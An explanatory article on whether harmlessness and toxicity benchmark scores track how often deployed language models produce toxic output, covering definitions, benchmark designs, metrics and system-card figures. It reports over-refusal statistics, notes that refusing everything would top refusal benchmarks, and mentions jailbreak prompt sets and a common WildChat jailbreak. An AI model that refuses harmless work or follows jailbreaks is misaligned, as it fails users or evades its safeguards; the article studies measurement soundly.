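# Do harmlessness benchmark scores track how often language models produce toxic output?

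## What is a toxic output, and what would it mean for a score to track its rate?

Toxic output is text from a language model that is abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning. A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. That writing contains insults, slurs and threats, so the model can produce them too. Developers usually test for toxic output before they release a model. They give it a fixed set of inputs, judge each reply, and publish the share that passed or failed. Such a test is called a benchmark, and many readers take a good result to mean that the model is seldom toxic in everyday use. That inference needs checking, because the inputs in everyday use differ from those in the benchmark.

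A prompt is the input a model responds to, such as a question, half a sentence to continue, or a conversation so far. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's input. The one for Llama-2-chat, which *SoFA* (2024) reprints, rules out "racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In training on human preferences, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer. A grader is the classifier, language model or person that decides whether a reply is toxic or unsafe. A multi-task model is one that people use for many kinds of work, such as chat, summarising, translation and coding.

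### Two ways of defining toxicity

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives short texts a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) adopted this definition for its benchmark of half-sentences from the web, and much later work did the same. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as 31 December 2026. The definition will still matter after that because so many published scores are based on it.

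Perspective's definition of toxicity fits chatbots poorly. Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, on the premise that rudeness drives people away. In a private exchange with a chatbot, only the user could leave, and the user may well have asked for the insult. Hartmann and colleagues doubt the premise even for comment sections, and cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on those feeds. They also point out that the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely exit from the discussion, while the instructions for labelling Perspective's training data required only one of the two.

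OpenAI tracks hate and harassment separately instead of using a single category of toxicity, as in its June 2026 study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Hate is abusive, demeaning or violent content that targets protected classes. Harassment is abusive, hostile or threatening content directed at a person or group outside the hate category. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation models, which are classifiers that developers can run on any text, lists the protected traits as race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. It gives hateful content about chess players as an example of harassment, since playing chess is not a protected trait.

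OpenAI's hate and harassment categories together cover most of what people mean by toxic output, but they differ from Perspective's category. A reply that swears at the weather could count as rude under Perspective's wording but as neither hate nor harassment under OpenAI's, so a rate measured under one definition is not a direct substitute for a rate measured under the other.

Neither definition depends on who wanted the text, which matters for a multi-task model because a faithful translation of a threatening letter is both good work and threatening text. Perspective scores a text without its context, so it cannot distinguish the translation from an actual threat, though a grader that reads the whole conversation might be able to.

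### Toxic language and harmful help

Harmlessness means not producing harmful content of any kind, including help with harmful requests, so it is broader than the absence of toxic output. Suppose a user asks how to shoplift and the model answers with a polite, well-organised guide. The reply is harmful and falls under OpenAI's "illicit" moderation category, but it isn't abusive. If the model instead refuses and calls the user a worthless thief, it has withheld the help but produced toxic output. Either failure can occur without the other, and there is no obvious reason why fixing one should fix the other.

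Harmlessness scores tend to mix toxic language with other failures, such as helping with harmful goals, and the mixture goes back to the definition of "harmless". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their definition of "harmless" included not being offensive or discriminatory, politely refusing to aid dangerous acts, and taking care with sensitive advice. They added that what counts as harmful varies with the people, the culture and the context. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds of failure in one training dataset. They invited paid workers to provoke the model into either helping with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or using toxic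 language. At each step the workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, mostly deciding for themselves what "harmful" meant.

Graders can also mix toxicity with other harms. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the instructions for a language model that grades harmlessness. The model has to consider whether the reply is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives consequential advice without care, then answer with a single yes or no.

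A harmlessness score can improve while the rate of toxic output stays the same. Suppose a model fails 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts, 80 by giving dangerous help and 20 by being abusive. Its successor fails 50, 30 by giving dangerous help and 20 by being abusive. The harmlessness score rises from 90% to 95%, but the rate of toxic output remains 2%, which only a breakdown by category would reveal. A single harmlessness score is therefore weak evidence about toxic output, even if the benchmark's prompts resemble real ones.

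### The production rate

The quantity that readers usually care about is the production rate: the share of a deployed model's responses to real users that are toxic. It depends on what users send and on how the model responds, and one can write it as a sum over prompts:

R = Σ p(x) · t(x)

Here x is a prompt, including the conversation up to that point and any system prompt. The term p(x) is the share of all the model's responses that are replies to x, and t(x) is the chance that a reply to x is toxic. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a civil reply one time and an abusive one the next.

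Suppose that 99.9% of prompts are ordinary and draw a toxic reply once in 100,000 times, while the other 0.1% are provocations that draw one in ten times. Out of every 100,000 prompts, the ordinary ones then produce about 1 toxic reply and the provocations produce 10, so 0.1% of prompts account for nearly all the toxic replies. If provocations became twice as common, the overall rate would almost double from 11 per 100,000, even with no change to the model.

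A benchmark failure rate has the same form, with the benchmark's mix of prompts in place of p(x). The mix of inputs a model receives, in a test or in use, is its prompt distribution. In use, the model's replies partly shape that distribution, since what a user types in the third message depends on the second reply.

The sum also leaves open what counts as one response. Williams and colleagues count turns, where a turn is one model response in a conversation, and give rates per 100,000 turns. For GPT-5.4 they report 39.0 for hate and 63.4 for harassment, together about one turn in a thousand. If those turns fell at random, a person who received 200 replies a month would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one that month. But users who ask for abuse get more of it, so the turns almost certainly don't fall at random, and the share of people affected should be lower. Counting conversations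 would give a different rate, because a ten-turn conversation with one toxic reply counts as toxic even though only a tenth of its turns are.

The choice of unit can greatly change a rate, as a measurement of users' messages rather than model outputs shows. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users' messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, quotes the results as 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. The first figure is seven times the second, although both describe the same traffic. With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had claimed, 0.07% would still be about 560,000 people.

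The rate also depends on whether "the model" includes any filter applied to its replies. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores together with a response. The model still writes its reply, and the developer's application decides whether to show it, block it or send it for review. Such a product has two production rates, one for the text the model writes and one for the text that reaches users. If a filter stops nine toxic replies in ten, the second rate is a tenth of the first. A benchmark run on the model without the filter is relevant to the first rate, and its score doesn't change when the filter improves.

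Any measured rate also applies only to the kind of use it was sampled from. Williams and colleagues use ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, the coding product Codex, and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. These exclusions leave out a lot of the work a multi-task model does. Their rates also depend on the judgments of a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, and include any errors it makes.

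### Level, direction and ranking

"Tracking" can mean at least three things, and a benchmark may manage one without the others.

A score tracks the level of the production rate if a reader can work out from it how often toxic output occurs. The score need not equal the rate. If a benchmark's failure rate were always a hundred times the production rate, a reader could divide by a hundred to get the production rate. A reader can't work out the rate from a Perspective score for a single text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, such a score does not correspond to prevalence (how common toxic text is in real traffic), because Jigsaw normalised its scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic examples.

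A score tracks direction if it rises and falls with the production rate from one version of a model to the next. This is a weaker requirement than tracking the level, and it is often what a developer needs when deciding whether to release a new version. Williams and colleagues treat direction and level as separate tests, which they call directional accuracy and rate calibration, and they consider rate calibration the more ambitious.

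A score tracks ranking if it orders a whole set of models the same way their production rates do. People rely on this when choosing among several models, and leaderboards implicitly offer it. A ranking can depend on the grader as well as on the models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old outputs from 37 models with a newer version of Perspective, and 24 places in the ranking changed.

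A score that gave the level accurately would get direction and ranking right too. The reverse does not hold, and one category from Williams and colleagues is enough to show it. Their study includes Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI benchmark of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For hate, the four GPT-5-series models came out as follows:

| Model | Benchmark failure rate, hate | Production rate, hate (per 100,000 turns) |
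|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

On direction the benchmark has a perfect record here. Both columns go up, then down, then up again.

The benchmark failure rate does not match the rate in production, and no simple conversion between the two works for both models. GPT-5.4's failure rate of 5.7% is 5,700 per 100,000, or about 146 times its production rate. For GPT-5, the ratio is over 1,000. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.4 would predict between 5 and 6 hateful turns per 100,000, but the graders found 39.

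The ranking fails too, despite the correct directions. By the benchmark, GPT-5.4 is about half as prone to hateful output as GPT-5. In production its rate was more than three times as high. The reason is that direction concerns only the sign of each step: the benchmark overstated the fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and the small rise that followed never made up the difference. (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 are too close in production to separate, given a sample of about 200,000 conversations for the former.)

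These four models come from one company and were compared in one category, so they show that the three senses can give different results, but not how often they do. The production column also reflects more than differences between the models, because its figures come from four different periods. Williams and colleagues found that rates often changed more while a single model was in use than between one model and its successor, though changes to the system prompt make that comparison less clear. Part of the disagreement over GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may therefore come from differences in what users typed. Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each product has its own users. One model may have a lower production rate only because its users are politer, and could produce toxic output more often than the other if both received the same prompts.

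## How do toxicity and harmlessness benchmarks arrive at a score?

A benchmark avoids the problem of different users by giving every model the same prompts. The meaning of its score depends on where the prompts come from, what the model has to do with them, who or what grades the replies, and how the grades are combined into one number. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that scores with the same familiar label often differ in their graders, calculations and definitions of success. One "safety score" in the catalogue measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, while another is a weighted measure of safety on medical requests.

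### Continuing web text

RealToxicityPrompts dates from 2020, when most language models simply continued a piece of text. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare online, so instead of sampling at random, the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and had the model supply the rest.

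Half of the full sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the first halves did, because the toxicity was usually in only one half of the sentence. At least a third of the prompts that count as non-toxic are therefore openings of toxic sentences, so they aren't a random sample of non-toxic text.

For each prompt the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Perspective scored them all. Write s(x, i) for the score of the i-th continuation of prompt x, N for the number of prompts and K for the number of continuations per prompt, here 25. Gehman and colleagues reported two numbers:

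Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σₓ maxᵢ s(x, i)

Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which maxᵢ s(x, i) ≥ 0.5

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged across prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones, and toxicity probability was 0.87 and 0.50, respectively.

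It is easy to read that last figure as "half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic", which would be wrong. If every continuation has the same chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is

1 − (1 − q)²⁵

If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the result is 2.5%. The published number can therefore be more than twenty times the rate for single continuations.

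A reader can't work out the rate of toxic continuations from a published toxicity probability alone. GPT-3's 0.50 on non-toxic prompts would correspond to a rate of about 2.7% per continuation if all the prompts were equally risky. If half of the prompts produced toxic text every time and the other half never did, the toxicity probability would also be 0.50, but the rate would be 50%. The true rate could be anywhere between these two figures.

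Both numbers also rise with the number of attempts. When Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, write without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100. A worst-case measure like this is useful for judging how bad the output can get, but two published values are comparable only if both tests used the same number of attempts.

Later users of the method often changed the number of continuations. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 17 languages. It used the first halves of whole documents as prompts, about 400 tokens long on average, and sampled ten continuations of up to 512 tokens each. With ten continuations instead of 25, a model with a 1% rate per continuation would have a toxicity probability of about 10% instead of 22%. But a longer continuation has more room for something toxic.

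Jain and colleagues mainly reported a third number, average toxicity, which is the mean of all the scores:

Average toxicity = (1/NK) Σₓ Σᵢ s(x, i)

The choice of metric can determine which model looks more toxic. In the languages with the most training text available, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity than the multilingual model Aya-101 (0.197 against 0.179) but a lower toxicity probability (0.264 against 0.340). GPT-3.5-Turbo's toxic continuations may have come from fewer prompts, or many of its continuations may have scored just below 0.5. These figures are consistent with either explanation.

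The closest match to a production rate would be the share of continuations that are toxic, which none of these three numbers gives. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) reports that share for five older chat models on 1,000 of the prompts. It ranged from 0.5% to 5.9% on toxic prompts and from zero to 1.9% on non-toxic ones. The sample included roughly 220 toxic prompts, so 0.5% is about one reply.

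### Hate without slurs

ToxiGen, released by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues in 2022, focuses on implicit hate, meaning sentences that demean a group without slurs or swear words, for instance by expressing surprise that one of its members is honest. It contains about 274,000 sentences, some hateful and some neutral. A language model generated them, with a classifier steering its word choices towards text that would be hard to classify.

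According to its title, the dataset is for detecting hate speech, but evaluators also use it to test models that generate text. The model receives one of the dataset's sentences and responds. A classifier fine-tuned to recognise implicit hate then labels the response, and the score is the share of responses it labels toxic.

Chat models tend to score very low on this test. Gugg and colleagues ran a cleaned-up version with 6,541 sentences and found toxic responses to at most 1.5% of the hateful inputs. Two of their five models had rates that rounded to zero, so the test could not distinguish between them in that setup.

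### Counting refusals

A different kind of benchmark appeared with chat models, in which the prompt is a harmful request and the model is supposed to decline. Wang, Li and colleagues released Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 such requests, in 2023. Gugg and colleagues used a classifier built on Longformer, a small language model for long texts, to decide whether each reply was a refusal. The score was the refusal rate, which ranged from 74.9% to 97.6% across their five models.

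Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *AIR-BENCH 2024*, a larger refusal benchmark, around 314 narrow kinds of risk that they extracted from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. Three language models drafted requests for each risk, and people edited the drafts, typically two or three times. GPT-4o then rewrote the requests in two ways, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority, such as a claim that experts endorse the request. The benchmark contains 5,694 prompts.

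The grader is also GPT-4o, with separate instructions for each risk. It gives 0 if the model helps, even with an ethical warning attached, 0.5 if the reply is ambiguous or evasive, and 1 if the model refuses. Zeng and colleagues found that its grades agreed closely with people's, with a kappa of 0.86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 would be perfect.) The main score is the share of replies graded 1. Across 22 models, it ranged from 15% for Databricks's DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

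A refusal rate of this sort is only loosely related to toxic output. One of the prompts asks the model to decide whether a bank's client should get a loan, and the model fails if it gives a decision. A refusal gets full marks even if it is abusive.

Scoring by refusal rate also rewards models that refuse too much. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would score 100% on both benchmarks, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal. Some benchmarks are designed to prevent this. Solanke describes one, NESSiE, which pairs a task where the model must withhold information with one where it must provide it, and the model passes only if it gets both right.

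### Comparing two replies

Some harmlessness scores come from comparisons instead of individual grades. Bai and colleagues had workers pick the more harmful of two replies in order to collect training data, and the same procedure can rank finished models. Two models answer the same prompt, a person or a language model picks the less harmful reply, and the score is the share of prompts on which a model wins. To put several models on one scale, evaluators can convert these win rates into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A lead of D points then corresponds to an expected win rate of

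1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

A win rate depends on the opponent and doesn't measure how often either model is toxic. Suppose one model is toxic on 2 prompts in 1,000 and its successor on 1 in 1,000. At most three of the 1,000 pairs contain a toxic reply. If the grader has to choose a winner every time, it must decide the rest on something else, such as whether one reply includes a warning. The successor could win anywhere from 30% to 70% of the comparisons, and its toxicity would have almost no effect on the result.

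### Collecting real failures

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from real users, but Williams and colleagues call the selection adversarial because it consists of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document reporting its tests of the new model, that its older standard tests had become relatively saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that further progress hardly showed. It therefore built a harder set around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses.

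The model under test writes a new reply to each conversation, and a grader checks the reply against OpenAI's content policies. The score is the safe completion rate, which is 100% minus the benchmark failure rate. OpenAI runs the test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

Choosing prompts this way puts older models at a disadvantage, because their failures helped determine which prompts were included. OpenAI makes a similar point about another test in the same card, a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). It expected GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often than Astra because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models. A newer model's lead on such a set may therefore be larger than it would be on prompts not selected for older models' mistakes.

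The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Prompts | Task | Grader | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 100,000 half-sentences from the web, spread across toxicity levels | Continue the text, 25 times | Perspective API | Average of the worst scores; share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
| ToxiGen | About 274,000 machine-written sentences, hateful and neutral | Respond to the sentence | Classifiers fine-tuned on hate speech | Share of responses labelled toxic |
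| Do-Not-Answer | 939 harmful requests | Reply to the request | Longformer classifier | Refusal rate |
| AIR-BENCH 2024 | 5,694 requests covering 314 risks from laws and policies | Reply to the request | GPT-4o | Refusal rate |
| Preference comparison | Any set of prompts | Two models reply to the same prompt | A person or a language model | Win rate or Elo rating |
| Challenging Prompts | Real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved | Write the next reply | Graders applying OpenAI's policies | Safe completion rate |

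### Inside one headline number

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) updates the AIR-BENCH design, and a single score from it can combine results across 335 risks and four languages. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, imitating a randomly chosen persona for each one to vary the phrasing, and the larger GPT-5.4 criticised the drafts. Each request also has a version that appeals to authority, and translations into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. Naphade tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, two per risk in each of the four languages, with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader.

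GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but neither answered any prompts, because moderation software on the developers' own interfaces blocked every request before it reached the model. The scores therefore reflect the blocking software, not what the models would have written. The software may also block harmless requests, which Naphade did not measure, and a filter that blocked everything would earn the same score.

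The other 12 models, which did answer, scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). These scores are average grades, not refusal rates. The grader still assigns 0, 0.5 or 1, as in the 2024 version, but Zeng and colleagues reported the share of 1s. A model that dodged every question without refusing would score 0.5 under Naphade's calculation and 0 under the 2024 one.

The average also obscures large differences between kinds of harm. xAI's Grok 4.3 came second among the 12 models with an overall score of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o, but on offensive language Grok scored 0.25 and GPT-4o scored 0.75. A reader who wanted to avoid toxic output and chose between the two by overall score would have picked the one that did worse on offensive language. The category scores are rough because each of the 335 risks contributes only eight prompts, but noise alone is unlikely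 to explain a gap of 0.50.

Rewriting the prompts alone changed the models' ranking. Naphade ran the 2024 prompts and the new English ones with the same grader and calculation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, dropping from second place to seventh among the models that answered. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose slightly.

### What developers currently report

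Anthropic's main figure is the rate of harmless responses to single messages that ask for something its usage policy forbids. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) gives 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 and calls the test saturated. The commentary describes refusals of harmless requests as a better test by then, and reports that they rose from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 to 0.23% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests.

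Scores have not risen with every model since. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 97.84% on the standard test, 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.6. The failure rate therefore nearly tripled, from roughly 0.8% to 2.2%. Part of the change could come from the test, since Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances and rearranged others. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's harmless response rates as high and its over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model.

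These percentages mainly measure whether Claude helps with forbidden requests, in categories such as drugs, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. A harmless response rate of 98% therefore doesn't mean that 2% of replies are toxic, even for the test prompts.

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On Challenging Prompts, it reports that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better in every category. Tests that combine images and text showed a small decline on hate, which OpenAI describes as not statistically significant. An appendix gives figures for two areas that have little to do with toxic language:

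| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe requests: safe replies | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biology, dual-use requests: safe replies | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Biology, harmless requests: not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Cybersecurity, chats from production: safety score | 98.3% | 97.0% |

Astra was much safer than its predecessor on dangerous biology requests, but it refused twice as many harmless ones (2.2% vs. 1.1%). It also did slightly worse on the cybersecurity chats. An average of the four rows would have shown only an improvement.

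OpenAI warns against comparing its results with figures from earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Even within one card, the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. OpenAI also writes that error rates on the Challenging Prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". It says the same about its tests of how Astra treats users under 18, which also concentrate on difficult cases.

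## What does a high score imply about the rate of toxic output in use?

A score of 99% on a harmlessness benchmark means the model failed 1% of the benchmark's prompts, not that 1% of its replies to real users are toxic. Benchmark designers choose prompts that are likely to make models fail, and such prompts are rare in real traffic. Williams and colleagues call the usual selection of prompts a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".

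Two tests of the same model on similar material can give very different failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 97.8% of replies from gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, were safe on jailbreak prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate. On threatening hate, in a harder set modelled on production conversations, OpenAI describes the model's score as similar to the 72.4% of an older model, o4-mini. The failure rate was therefore about 2% on the first test and about 28% on the second, so the two figures cannot both be the model's failure rate in production.

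If one divides the traffic into hateful requests and everything else, the sum over prompts that gives the production rate reduces to two terms:

R = h · b + (1 − h) · o

Here h is the share of prompts that are hateful requests, b is the chance of a toxic reply to one of them, and o is the chance of a toxic reply to any other prompt. A benchmark made up of hateful requests measures b but not h or o.

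### A better score with a worse rate

Suppose that 0.1% of users' requests are hateful. (For comparison, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation model flagged 0.14% of turns for hate in a collection of a million chatbot conversations.) Model A gives a toxic reply to 1% of hateful requests and 0.05% of ordinary requests. Model B gives a toxic reply to 5% of hateful requests and 0.01% of ordinary requests.

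| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark of hateful requests | 99% | 95% |
| Toxic replies to hateful requests, per 100,000 turns | 1 | 5 |
| Toxic replies to ordinary prompts, per 100,000 turns | 50 | 10 |
| Production rate, per 100,000 turns | 51 | 15 |

A is five times safer than B on the benchmark but produces more than three times as much toxic output in use. The benchmark correctly shows that A handles hateful requests better, but such requests are so rare that this advantage prevents only 4 toxic replies per 100,000 turns, while A's weakness on ordinary prompts adds 40.

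Reading the failure rates as production rates would also greatly overestimate toxic output. A's 1% would become 1,000 toxic replies per 100,000 turns, about 20 times too many, and B's 5% would become 5,000, over 300 times too many. But the benchmark can also underestimate toxic output. If A's developer trained it to refuse every hateful request, its score would rise to 100% while its production rate fell only from 51 to 50 per 100,000 turns.

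A model can plausibly produce toxic text even when the request isn't hateful. It might write abusive dialogue for the villain of a story, repeat the insults when summarising an angry email thread, or make a joke that becomes offensive. Training a model to refuse hateful requests may do little to prevent these outputs.

Developers' claims are often about b alone. For example, OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Astra could do so and still have a higher production rate than Sol, as A does compared with B.

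Which model is preferable depends on the reader's concern. Someone whose service is likely to attract trolls might sensibly choose A, because a determined troll will send many hateful requests and A refuses more of them. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional evaluations crucial for stress-testing models and finding rare, serious failures. But it is a mistake to use the results of these evaluations to estimate how often ordinary users will see toxic output.

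### When a ranking does carry over

Model A has the lower production rate if

h · (b_B − b_A) > (1 − h) · (o_A − o_B)

The left side is A's advantage over B on hateful requests, and the right side is its disadvantage on ordinary prompts. If A is at least as good as B on ordinary prompts, the benchmark ranking holds no matter how rare hateful requests are.

If A is worse than B on ordinary prompts, which model produces more toxic output depends on how common hateful requests are. With the figures above, the two models produce toxic replies at the same rate when hateful requests make up about 1% of traffic. On a product where they made up 2%, A would produce about 69 toxic replies per 100,000 turns and B about 110, which matches the benchmark ranking. At 0.1%, A would produce more toxic replies than B despite its better benchmark score.

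The inequality also assumes that both models face the same traffic, that the grader treats their replies alike, and that the benchmark's prompts rank the models in the same order as real hateful requests would. The last assumption may fail if, for example, the models respond differently to an elaborate jailbreak but identically to the blunt insults users actually type.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour on toxic and ordinary prompts can go together. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave seven open models a set of toxic prompts and a set of non-toxic ones, and scored the output with Perspective API. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, except that Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored very close to each other on both, swapped places. The two models tuned to follow instructions did best on each set.

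The same may not hold for current chat models. Five of the seven models were not tuned to follow instructions, and toxicity on non-toxic prompts varied widely, from 2.6% to 21.7%. Reversals are more likely between models with similar toxicity rates. The non-toxic prompts were also snippets of text for the models to continue, which is not what most people send to a chatbot.

Ordinary prompts can produce most of a model's toxic output if they make up nearly all of its traffic. In the same results, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a toxicity figure of 62.8% on toxic prompts and 2.6% on non-toxic ones. If these figures were the percentages of responses that were toxic, and toxic prompts made up 0.1% of traffic, about 98% of the model's toxic output would come from non-toxic prompts. This calculation is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues define the figure loosely and at one point describe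 it as an average toxicity score.

### Weighting failures by prevalence

One way to make a refusal benchmark more informative is to multiply its failure rate by the prevalence of the matching kind of request:

Estimated rate = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

AIR-BENCH 2024 has a public leaderboard with refusal rates by category, and WildChat offers rough prevalences. Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by giving people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations published. They gathered the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 and ran OpenAI's moderation model over them. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the formula gives:

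| Category | Refusal rate on AIR-BENCH 2024 | Prevalence in WildChat | Estimated failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

Haiku refused similar shares of the requests about violence and about sexual content. But the estimated rate for sexual content is almost ten times the rate for violence, because sexual content was much more common in WildChat.

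Weighting can also change which of two models looks safer overall. Averaged over the four categories, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct 8B refused 83%. Weighting each category by prevalence gives about 2,000 failures per 100,000 turns for Opus and about 1,370 for Llama. Nearly all of the difference comes from sexual content, which Opus refused less often (69% against 80%). Opus still had fewer failures on hate and toxicity (13 per 100,000 turns against 25), so the total would mislead a reader who cares about toxic output.

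The formula covers only the first term of the production rate, h · b, and leaves out toxic replies to ordinary prompts. For model A in the earlier example, it would give 1 toxic reply per 100,000 turns instead of 51, and for B, 5 instead of 15. Multiplying both failure rates by the same prevalence can't change their order, so A would still look safer than B even though A produces more toxic replies.

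In other respects the formula overestimates the rate of toxic output, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor toxic. Zeng and colleagues count even evasive replies as failures. Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague's accent and the model offers a harmless one about office coffee. That reply isn't toxic, even though the model didn't refuse.

Replies of this kind may have become more common since 2024. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models with a method it calls safe-completions, which focuses on whether the reply is safe instead of whether the request is allowed. The method aims to give as much help as the safety policy permits. The better such training works, the worse a refusal rate is as a measure of safety, and it is an even worse measure of toxic output.

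The prevalence figures are also uncertain. The moderation model flags text that looks hateful, whether or not the user is requesting hateful text. A user who pastes in a racist comment and asks how to report it may trigger the flag, while a politely worded request for a racist joke may not. WildChat's 0.14% also excludes harassment, which has its own category at 0.70%. Adding the two categories without accounting for overlap would raise the estimate for Haiku from 7 to about 41 per 100,000.

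WildChat is also not typical of chatbot use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymity of their service may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. A small group can have a large effect on such data. Only 211 users, about one in a thousand, sent the most common jailbreak, but it appeared 3,903 times and produced a flagged reply 62% of the time.

Prevalence also varies between products. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot services shared through public links. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2.9% of users' messages overall, less than half the 6.05% in WildChat. The share ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, a search-oriented service, to 4.0% on xAI's Grok. If hate made up the same share of flags on both, the formula would give the same model an estimated rate about three times as high on Grok's traffic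 as on Perplexity's.

Replies followed a similar pattern, with the moderation model flagging 1.8% of Perplexity's and 6.3% of Grok's. On all five services, conversations with more toxic user messages also tended to have more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues could only study conversations that someone had chosen to share, so the percentages may not hold for private use. Still, the differences between services show why the rate of toxic replies on one is a poor guide to the rate on another.

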